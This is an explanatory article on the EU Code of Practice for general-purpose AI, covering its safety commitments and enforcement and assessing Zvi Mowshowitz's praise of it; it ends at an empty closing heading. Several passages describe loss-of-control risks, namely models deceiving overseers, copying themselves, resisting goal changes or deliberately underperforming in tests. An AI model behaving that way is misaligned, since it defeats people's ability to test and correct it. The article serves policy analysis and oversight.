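# Zvi Mowshowitz on the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and who signed it

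## What is the EU Code of Practice, and who is Zvi Mowshowitz?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that make large AI models. The European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, published it on 10 July 2025 to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. About a week later, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, called the Code "surprisingly excellent" in the issue *AI #125* (2025) and said it might have useful teeth.

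### The law behind the Code

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act defines such a model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Because breadth is hard to measure in borderline cases, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set an approximate threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) on a large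 dataset. The threshold is only a guide, so a model above it may not count if it lacks generality, and a versatile model below it may still count.

Article 53 sets the duties that come with this status. They fall on the provider, the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must

- keep technical documentation ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
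- give documentation to the companies that build products on the model;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers of genuinely open-source models can be exempt from the two documentation duties, but not from the other two. A company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation used for the original. The European Commission also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it only internally but that use is essential to a service it offers to others.

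Heavier duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model meets this definition if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the definition requires, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. Open-source models with systemic risk get no exemption.

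In July 2025 the class already included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the European think tank interface, reported that the drafters of the Code had 5 to 15 providers in mind, but about 33 models were above the threshold. They treat this as a mismatch between intended and actual scope. Part of the mismatch arises because the first figure counts providers and the second counts models, and one provider can have several models above the threshold.

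artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four further obligations for providers of these models. The provider must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". It must also track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The list does not specify which dangers a company has to test for, how much risk is too much, or how a regulator would recognise an adequate assessment.

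Soder and Prović say legislators deliberately kept the wording broad so that it would survive changes in the technology. The detail would ordinarily have come from European standards bodies such as CEN-CENELEC. Those bodies can take years to write a standard, and the rules were due to apply in August 2025, so a code of practice served as a stopgap.

### How the Code was written

The AI Office organised the drafting under Article 56 of the Act, which says it may invite model providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, with support from civil society, academia and industry. The Office must aim for a text that covers at least the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. It gave the drafting to 13 independent experts, who served as chairs and vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, co-wrote the Safety and Security chapter. More than 1,000 participants from companies,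 universities, civil society and governments commented in workshops and in writing over eleven months.

The experts produced drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The Act required a finished code by 2 May 2025, but the final text came out on 10 July, ten weeks late and only three weeks before the obligations began to apply. If no code had been ready by 2 August, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

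In *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the law firm Freshfields compared the Code's third draft with the final text and found that the Transparency chapter had become more cautious and less prescriptive, while the Copyright chapter had replaced most of its "best efforts" wording with firm commitments. The drafters merged the Safety and Security chapter's sixteen commitments into ten, which brings the Code to twelve in all, with one each for transparency and copyright. On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, as recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025).

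The first two chapters are short and mostly administrative. Under the Transparency chapter, a company documents each model before release, including its architecture, training data, computation and energy use, and keeps the record for ten years. The chapter includes a standard form for this. The company gives the AI Office the information on request. It gives businesses that build on the model part of the information without being asked, and any further details they need within 14 days. Under the Copyright chapter, a company adopts a single copyright policy for all its models in the EU. Its web crawlers, the programs that collect training data, must not get around paywalls, must skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent infringers, and must obey machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt files. The company also takes technical steps to stop its models from reproducing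 protected works, and gives rightsholders a contact point for complaints. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that following these measures does not guarantee compliance with copyright law, which is for the courts to decide.

### What signing does in law

The Code is voluntary, but the Act binds every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. A signatory, a company that has formally agreed to follow the Code or one of its chapters, can demonstrate compliance with the Act by showing that it follows the Code. Any other company must persuade the Commission that it has what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

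Under the second paragraph of Article 55, providers of the most capable models "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A company that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it obeys the law as far as the standard covers the obligation. A company that follows a code gets no such presumption under the Act.

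CSET told its readers that the Code offered a "presumption of conformity" and called this a strong incentive to sign, but Freshfields had ruled that out the day after the Code was published. The EU's legislators have since ruled it out too, in an amending law of July 2026, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Its preamble says that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". For the same reason, the legislators withdrew the Commission's power to approve a code through an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations and publishes its assessment.

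Signing the Code does not add to a company's legal duties. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, quotes the Code's description of itself as guidance that creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. Abandoning a commitment breaks a promise and weakens a signatory's proof of compliance, but it is not in itself illegal.

The benefits of signing are mostly practical. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it committed to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code. A company can also sign only some chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to prove compliance on transparency and copyright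 by other means.

Soder and Prović expected companies outside the Code to face closer scrutiny, and thought most providers would sign for that reason. They made this forecast a year before the AI Office could enforce anything. The Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. CSET made a related but seemingly safer point, that a company that refuses to sign can still use the Code to judge how much depth and rigour the Commission will expect from it.

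### Zvi Mowshowitz and his newsletter

Mowshowitz covers AI mainly through a very long weekly newsletter. He quotes researchers, journalists, company staff and politicians, often from their posts on X, and adds comments ranging from one dry line to several paragraphs. *AI #125* has 28 sections, on subjects such as surveys of chatbot use at work, an anime companion from Elon Musk's xAI, the break-up of a coding start-up and the US decision to let Nvidia resume selling certain AI chips to China. Many headings recur from week to week, including "The Quest for Sane Regulations", where he collects news of laws and policy.

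The tone is informal and opinionated. Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI after a year, wrote that safety there was "more of a thing than you might guess" from reading Mowshowitz. He added that the company focused more on practical risks, such as abuse and help with biological weapons, than on AI systems that seek power. Mowshowitz reprinted the passage, welcomed it, and replied that "their safety focus is not my safety focus."

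Mowshowitz's own focus is the loss of human control over advanced AI. He explains his reasoning in the same issue, where he discusses a talk by the policy researcher Helen Toner, who had asked whether future AI systems will still basically be tools. He thinks they won't, because companies have strong commercial reasons to build general systems that act on their own, and are already building them. Once such systems are more intelligent and competitive than people, he expects things to go badly for people by default, even without a dramatic event such as an AI coup. He thinks aligning the systems, that is, getting them to pursue the aims their makers intend, is necessary but not sufficient, because humans would also need some arrangement that keeps them able to steer what happens next. He calls the odds poor but does not call the case hopeless. He is less certain whether current methods will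 carry AI that far. His default answer, which he marks as low confidence, is that they can go quite far.

This explains which parts of a law he focuses on. When a poll found that most Trump voters wanted AI companies to get permission before training on writers' work, he observed that the question had nothing to do with the risks he worries about. His specific comments on the Code in that issue are about the Safety and Security chapter, not copyright or transparency. That chapter bears on his main subject because the European Commission counts loss of control over a model among the systemic risks that providers must assess.

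Mowshowitz comments on the Code in short passages of his weekly issues. *AI #125* has two sentences about it in the introduction and about 150 words under "The Quest for Sane Regulations", some of them quoted from another researcher. Nvidia chip sales get many times more space. He cites none of the Code's measures by number, and he builds on what Bengio and the journalist Shakeel Hashim had already picked out. He is well informed and has firm views about which risks matter, but his verdict is a quick reading with only a few lines of argument behind it.

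## What does the Safety and Security chapter require?

The Safety and Security chapter describes how a company that makes a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk should look for dangers in the model, decide whether they are acceptable, reduce them and report to the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text, which contains ten commitments, each divided into numbered measures, as well as a glossary and four appendices. Many measures call for methods that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Companies therefore have to update their methods as the field advances.

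### Finding and analysing the risks

Commitment 1 requires a company to write a Safety and Security Framework that explains how it will assess and limit systemic risks across its models. The Framework covers how the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will need as its models become more capable, who is responsible for what, and whether outsiders such as governments influence its decisions. It also estimates when one of the company's models will reach a higher level of risk than any of its existing ones. The company reviews the Framework at least every 12 months after a model's release, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it.

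Measure 1.2 requires two levels of checking. During development, the company runs lighter tests, often automated, at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it carries out a full assessment, in which it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

Commitment 2 covers identification. Every company must assess the four "specified" risks in Appendix 1.4:

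- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents involving such materials much easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding software flaws automatically.
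- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Measure 2.1 also requires the company to list other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The examples in Appendix 1.1 include mental health, discrimination, child sexual abuse material and concentration of power. The company then considers where each risk could come from, including what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what tools and human oversight it has. A risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through products built on the model. The company makes that judgement itself, then writes scenarios describing how each systemic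 risk could lead to harm.

Commitment 3 covers analysis, for which the company gathers background evidence, tests the model, maps the steps by which harm could occur, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. The company also keeps monitoring the model after release. Appendix 3 sets demanding rules for the tests. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, with at least the skill of a realistic attacker, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The rules for the final estimate are looser, allowing either a probability range or a label such as "moderate".

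### Acceptable risk and safeguards

Under Commitment 4, the company sets its own limits on acceptable risk. For each of the four specified risks, it defines measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It adds a safety margin for uncertainty and proceeds with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, then reassess the risks.

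The chapter gives no figure for how much risk is too much. Henry Papadatos, in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), contrasts this with US aviation, where the regulator allows less than one catastrophic accident per billion flight hours. He wants regulators to work towards similar limits for AI, but concedes that they are hard to define while the science is so young. In *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), ALLAI, a Dutch AI policy organisation, objects to letting commercial companies decide which risks to society are acceptable, and argues that a company releasing a risky model should at least have to show a public benefit.

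Companies set their limits in advance, and CSET sees some protection in this because they cannot then adjust the limits to suit a release. CSET is only partly right, because Measure 1.3 lets a company revise its Framework. But the company must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it.

Commitment 5 requires safeguards that withstand attempts to get around them. The measure lists examples, such as filtering training data, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and opening access in stages, but does not require any particular one.

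Commitment 6 covers theft and leaks. The company defines a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside groups without state backing. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Appendix 4 lists protections such as encryption, background checks and isolated environments that stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. A company can replace a listed protection with another that achieves the same purpose. The commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose parameters anyone can already download.

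### Reports, responsibilities and records

Commitment 7 requires a Model Report for each model, although closely related models can share one. The company must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that justification. It must also include its test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. Measure 7.7 requires the company to give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. A company acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay.

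The company can release the model before the AI Office has read the report. In *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre think tank, Torchio and Goodger (2025) warn that regulators may therefore discover a new danger too late, and want companies to share interim reports before release. Papadatos points out that models a company uses only for its own research also fall outside the Code, although they are a significant source of loss-of-control risk.

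Commitment 8 covers who within the company is responsible for systemic risk. A company can meet it, for example, by having a board committee oversee that risk and assigning the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The company must provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for this work, and promote a healthy risk culture.

Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm to which the model directly or indirectly led:

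- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns of its model's involvement. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It sends reports to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, and must keep its incident records for at least five years.

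Commitment 10 requires a company to keep detailed technical documentation for at least ten years after release and hand it over on request. Under Measure 10.2, the public gets much less information than the AI Office. A company publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". It can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards, but the summary of a Model Report must still describe, at a high level, the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in place. The measure sets no deadline, and the chapter does not require companies to publish incident reports.

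Papadatos writes that companies "must publish" these summaries, without mentioning the condition. CSET does mention the condition, and regrets how much it limits public scrutiny. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the provision "underwhelming" in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*.

### External evaluation and access

Appendix 3.5 requires independent external evaluators to test the model for each systemic risk during the full assessment, in addition to the company's own tests. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and adequate information security, and be financially independent of the company and outside its control. A company can skip external evaluation in two cases.

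The first exception applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, as Appendix 2 defines it. The reference model must have either gone on the market before the chapter was published or passed a full assessment under the Code. The company must also know the reference model well enough to compare the two, which will usually rule out a competitor's closed model. The new model must score no higher on tests of general ability and of the specific risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The company compares the models separately for each risk, so a model might need outside testing for cyber offence but not for manipulation.

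The second exception applies if the company started looking for qualified evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot find any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

ALLAI worries that companies will avoid outside testing just by declaring a model similarly safe, when even models of similar design can pose different risks in different uses. Torchio and Goodger are less concerned, since companies want new releases to stand out. The text supports them on flagship models, because a model that is clearly more capable than its predecessors does not qualify as similarly safe. The second exception is easier to abuse, because the chapter does not say how many evaluators a company must approach or what terms it must offer them. Companies must justify either exception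 in their Model Reports.

Appendix 3.4 covers what evaluators need before a model is released. Where appropriate, a company should let them see the model's internal calculations and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and let them test the version with the fewest safeguards. That version shows what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. Evaluators also need enough computing power and time. The appendix suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

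Measure 3.5 provides for outside testing after release. The company must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the matching version with the fewest safeguards, and to both versions' chains of thought where these exist. It must publish its criteria for selecting applicants. It must not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, such as not misusing user data, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The "similarly safe or safer" exception applies here too.

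### An invented example

Fennmark is an invented company that plans to release a model in 2027, its first above the threshold for systemic risk. The table covers the model from notification to a serious incident.

| Date | What happens | What Fennmark must do next |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Fennmark learns that its planned training run will exceed 10^25 operations. | Notify the Commission by 18 January (AI Act, Article 52). |
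| 11 January | It notifies the Commission. | Approve its Framework within four weeks, by 8 February, and at least two weeks before release (Measure 1.1). |
| 8 February | It approves the Framework. | Give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, by 15 February (Measure 1.4). |
| February to April | Fennmark and external evaluators test the model. | Complete the full assessment before release (Measure 1.2). |
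| 3 May | It releases the model. | Give the AI Office the Model Report by the same day (Measure 7.7). |
| 9 August | It learns that criminals used the model to break into a retailer's network and steal customer data. | Send a first incident report within five days, by 14 August (Measure 9.3). |
| 13 August | It sends the first report. | Send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, starting by 10 September (Measure 9.3). |
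| 20 September | It resolves the incident. | Send a final report within 60 days, by 19 November (Measure 9.3). |
| 3 November | The model is still among its most capable, and its abilities have changed since May. | Have given the AI Office an updated Model Report by this date (Measure 7.6). |

If the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted a power grid, Fennmark would have had two days to report it instead of five. It might also have to update its Model Report well before November. In May it argued that the risk of cyberattacks was acceptable, and the chapter lists serious incidents among the evidence that can undermine such an argument. If Fennmark concludes that the risk is no longer acceptable, Measure 4.2 requires it to act, for instance by strengthening its safeguards or withdrawing the model.

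### What changed after the third draft

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen safety commitments. The drafters reduced these to ten, partly by moving some into measures and appendices, so a duty may remain even if it no longer has its own commitment. For example, Torchio and Goodger write that the final text dropped "adequacy assessments". These no longer have a separate commitment, but Measure 1.3 still requires companies to check whether their Framework is adequate.

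They also say that the drafters removed whistleblower protection, but "weakened" is more accurate. In the third draft, companies promised not to retaliate against workers who reported systemic risks to the authorities. The final Measure 8.3 lists non-retaliation only as one example of a sign of a healthy risk culture. EU whistleblower law still applies, but the chapter's chairs described current legal protections as limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel.

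Two other commitments became less strict. The third draft required companies to meet at least SL3, a security level defined by the research organisation RAND. The final text lets each company set its own security goal, though it must still plan for similar attackers. The third draft also called for external assessments of systemic risk as a whole, including tests of the model, while the final version requires only the model tests to be external.

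The list of risks changed in the other direction. The third draft separated the main systemic risks from others that companies could merely consider. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) objected that leaving fundamental rights out of the main group could mislead companies about their duties. The final text drops the division, a change that ALLAI welcomed, as did Torchio and Goodger. Some ranking remains, because companies must always assess the four specified risks but decide for themselves whether a risk such as discrimination is systemic.

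IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that a group of members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, alleged that public transparency measures had been removed at the last minute and rules on assessing and reducing risk weakened. They also objected that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. On transparency, the change since the third draft is smaller than the complaint suggests. That draft already limited publication to what was necessary for assessing and reducing risk, though it referred to information relevant to public understanding, while the final version refers to summaries of two documents.

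The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also complained that the Code's safeguards had become "considerably diluted" since the first draft, although it welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to avoid external assessment. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, by contrast, said the Code was still too prescriptive and went beyond the AI Act, while acknowledging that the final safety measures were more streamlined.

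## What did Mowshowitz say about the Code, and does it hold up?

When the Commission published the Code, Mowshowitz said only that he had not analysed it and presumed it would be endorsed. A week later, in *AI #125*, he wrote that the safety chapter resembles what Anthropic and, to a lesser extent, Google and OpenAI were already doing, but goes further in places, "especially in terms of formalizations and filings of reports". He thought signing would oblige the top labs to improve their outside testing, and that they could manage it. His remark about teeth is a separate claim about enforcement, and he gives no argument for it.

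He does not explain why the Code's quality surprised him, but his other comments that month suggest his standards. He argued that rules aimed at particular uses of AI miss the main dangers, which lie in the most capable models themselves. He accepted the amount of computation used in training as an imperfect but workable way to decide which models to cover. The Safety and Security chapter fits both views. He also reviewed Anthropic's proposed transparency rules, which would have the largest developers publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and protect whistleblowers. He considered these rules the bare minimum, worth having but far from enough.

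The Code is much stronger than Anthropic's proposal on testing and reporting to a regulator, but weaker on publication and whistleblower protection. By Mowshowitz's own standards, "excellent" suits some parts of the chapter better than others.

### Comparison with existing practice

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects passages from companies' public documents that are relevant to each measure in the safety section of the Code's third draft. The passages come from safety frameworks, model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results) and similar material from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Most of the measures had relevant passages from at least five companies.

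This supports Mowshowitz's view that much of the chapter was familiar to the leading labs, but it is weaker evidence about how far the Code goes beyond their practice. Five companies are fewer than half of those reviewed, and a relevant passage may fall well short of what the measure requires. For example, a promise to consult outside experts is relevant to a rule on independent testing but does not satisfy it. The researchers say that their comparison does not indicate legal compliance. They also worked from what companies had written, and a company may do less than it promises or more than it publishes. The drafters later relaxed some of the third draft's more demanding measures, including the fixed security level, so the final text may be closer to existing practice.

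The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the policies of eight developers with the final text of the Code, but only with its measures on governance and reporting. Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies predate the Code, so they show what those two companies had already promised when Mowshowitz wrote. The table gives the main findings for the five Western developers.

| Developer and date of policy | Who decides on release | Auditing | Informing public authorities |
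|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose decisions then go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Audits of the security programme, for models that need its ASL-3 level of protection | Tells the US government if a model needs more than the lower ASL-2 level |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can reverse the decision | Independent security audits for models with "High" capability | No written requirement |
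| Google DeepMind, September 2025 (some details from an earlier version) | Internal councils approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold | Mentioned only as an example of a safeguard | Shares relevant information when a model reaches a critical capability level |
| Meta, July 2025 | A leadership team, with no indication of who belongs to it | None mentioned | None listed; Meta points to its model cards and research papers |
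| xAI, August 2025 | Not clearly defined | None mentioned | May notify authorities where warranted |

The institute found no published safety framework for any of the three Chinese developers it examined, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. But unlike OpenAI, Z.ai had a written policy of promptly telling a regulator when a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk.

Mowshowitz was right to put Anthropic closest to the Code, but even Anthropic's policy requires less than the Code does. Measure 8.1 calls for someone, such as a head of internal audit, to assure the board that the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. The audits Anthropic and OpenAI had promised mainly concern security. Anthropic also planned a roughly annual outside review of whether it was keeping its procedural commitments, which is closer to what the measure describes.

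The difference in reporting is larger. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to publish selected information about their models, and OpenAI reserved the right to redact its summaries. A signatory must give the AI Office a detailed report on every model the chapter covers, normally without redactions, even if the tests found nothing alarming. The evidence for Mowshowitz's comparison is strongest on formal procedures and filings, which he singled out.

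Industry groups thought the Code demanded too much. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) quotes a statement by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, that the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Earlier that month, the chief executives of leading European companies had called for a two-year pause in applying the Act and the Code, citing the Act's complexity and its effect on European competitiveness, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The rules for general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

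The findings of Stelling and colleagues count against the complaint about burden, at least for the largest developers. A company that already does most of what a measure requires has to add only the rest. Transformer, citing Politico, noted that Mistral, a French developer much smaller than its American rivals, called the rules "manageable". The complaint is stronger for companies whose policies cover less. Meta and xAI would have to create audit functions that their frameworks did not mention. xAI's framework also allows the benefits of releasing a model to outweigh a risk that a particular benchmark reveals, whereas a signatory must first judge the risk acceptable against criteria it set in advance.

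The gap between the Code and ordinary practice will also change over time, because many measures call for state-of-the-art methods. Siméon Campos, one of Stelling's co-authors, said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, that the Code focuses on outcomes, which leaves companies room to innovate. The drawback is uncertainty about what counts as good enough. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the Code settles what makes a safety practice state of the art. The memo recommends treating the term as a process to which a wide range of experts contribute. If the leading companies define it alone, the Code could require little more than what they already do.

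### Outside testing

Mowshowitz wrote that signatories would have to give external researchers "jailbroken" versions of their models for independent evaluation of all systemic risks, and guarantee access to qualified researchers. A jailbroken model is one whose safeguards have been bypassed. The closest thing in the chapter is the version with the fewest safeguards, which companies should give evaluators where appropriate. His summary gets the general rule right but omits the exceptions for models that are "similarly safe or safer" and for companies that cannot find qualified evaluators.

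The general rule is still a real change, because OpenAI's policy, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, provides for independent evaluation when the company considers it warranted. For GPT-5, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group did review external as well as internal assessments. It concluded that GPT-5-Thinking had reached the "High" threshold, so the model needed stronger safeguards before release. Outside testers then took part in extensive attempts to break those safeguards. This supports Mowshowitz's view that companies can do what the Code requires.

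However, OpenAI's policy covers a narrower range of risks than the Code. It tracks three categories: biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. It doesn't track harmful manipulation, which outside testing under the Code has to cover unless an exception applies.

How much outside testing increases will depend on how often companies use the exceptions. Anthropic's treatment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how a careful company might handle an intermediate release. Anthropic decided that its own policy did not require a comprehensive capability assessment because the model was not "notably more capable" than earlier ones. It ran automated tests, compared the model with its predecessors and concluded that it could rule out the more dangerous capabilities that would trigger its ASL-4 protections.

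The Code's exception for similarly safe models follows comparable reasoning but seems stricter, since it allows only minor increases in test scores that do not materially raise the risk. The Code could therefore require outside testing of a model that is too similar to its predecessor to trigger Anthropic's full assessment. Even so, companies release many modest updates, and some will qualify for the exception.

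A shortage of evaluators could be a bigger obstacle. Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the threshold for systemic risk in 2025. Testing each model separately for the four specified risks would take up to 132 evaluations. The real number would be lower, because one team can test for several risks and some models would be exempt. But each evaluation needs independent evaluators with the right expertise and security, and the drafters evidently expected that companies would sometimes fail to find them. Mowshowitz's claim that "it definitely could be done" is convincing for one company with one flagship model, but less certain for the whole industry.

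His phrase about guaranteed access also needs qualifying, because companies choose which evaluators get access after release. A qualified researcher can apply but has no individual right to be accepted.

### Are these risks "systemic"?

Mowshowitz quoted David Manheim, who thought the Act and the Code had correctly identified some of the critical risks of advanced AI but wrote that these are "in no sense" systemic risks as people use the term elsewhere. In finance, for example, a risk is systemic when one failure can spread through connected institutions, as when a bank's collapse endangers its lenders. A person who uses a model to help build a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe without any such chain of failures.

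The drafters had little choice about the name, because a code meant to help companies comply with the Act had to use the Act's term. Manheim's criticism therefore applies mainly to the legislators, and he directed it at the Act first.

The objection does not affect what companies must do about the four specified risks, since the Code describes each of them separately. It matters more for dangers that are systemic in the ordinary sense. If many banks relied on the same model to assess loans, for example, one flaw could lead them all to make the same mistake at once. A company that tests its model in isolation could easily miss this danger, which depends on how many institutions use the model and for what. The Code leaves the company to judge whether such a danger counts as systemic.

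Other critics objected to the Code's choice of risks. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while reducing transparency requirements overall. It considered this a particular concern for smaller organisations. Mowshowitz worries chiefly about loss of control, so a rulebook that makes companies test for that risk has obvious appeal for him. Someone who doubts that such risks are real or measurable will see the same requirement as a costly distraction.

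### Does the Code have teeth?

The Code contains no penalties of its own, so any enforcement comes from the AI Act. Under Article 91, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model for the evaluation, including its source code. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the AI Office to a model that may pose a systemic risk, which can prompt an evaluation.

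Article 93 goes further by allowing the Commission to require a provider to comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The two sides may first hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers safeguards during those talks, the Commission can make that voluntary offer legally binding.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Guidelines Draft Hones Copyright Specifications* (2025) explains. The limit is therefore €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million, and €3 billion for a company with a turnover of €100 billion. For some companies, withdrawal would be the greater threat. If a model sold in Europe brings in more than 3% of a company's turnover, losing that income for a year would cost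 more than the largest possible fine.

Signing can reduce these penalties. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Article 101 of the Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, because it requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine. But signatories do not get a presumption of conformity, so the AI Office may still decide that their measures fall short of what the Act requires.

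The AI Office had no enforcement powers for the first year, which limited the Code's force. For models already on the market when the obligations began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). This group includes all the models that CSET named as examples of systemic risk in July 2025. By 2027, newer models will have replaced most of them as their makers' flagships, which reduces the delay's effect on safety.

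A more lasting weakness is that a company can release a model before the AI Office has read the Model Report. The Office's strongest powers are therefore better suited to correcting a company's conduct than to preventing the first harm. Withdrawing a model is also much less effective when anyone can download its parameters, because the company cannot recall copies people have already downloaded.

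The Commission must also be willing to use its powers. The largest fines would fall mostly on American companies, and Bertuzzi reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing them to sign the Code. A large fine over AI safety could start a trade dispute.

The requests for information that the AI Office sent in August 2026 are the mildest of its formal tools, and receiving one does not mean a company has broken the law. But a company that ignores a formal request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, can face a fine for that alone.

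## Which companies signed, and why did xAI and Meta hold back?

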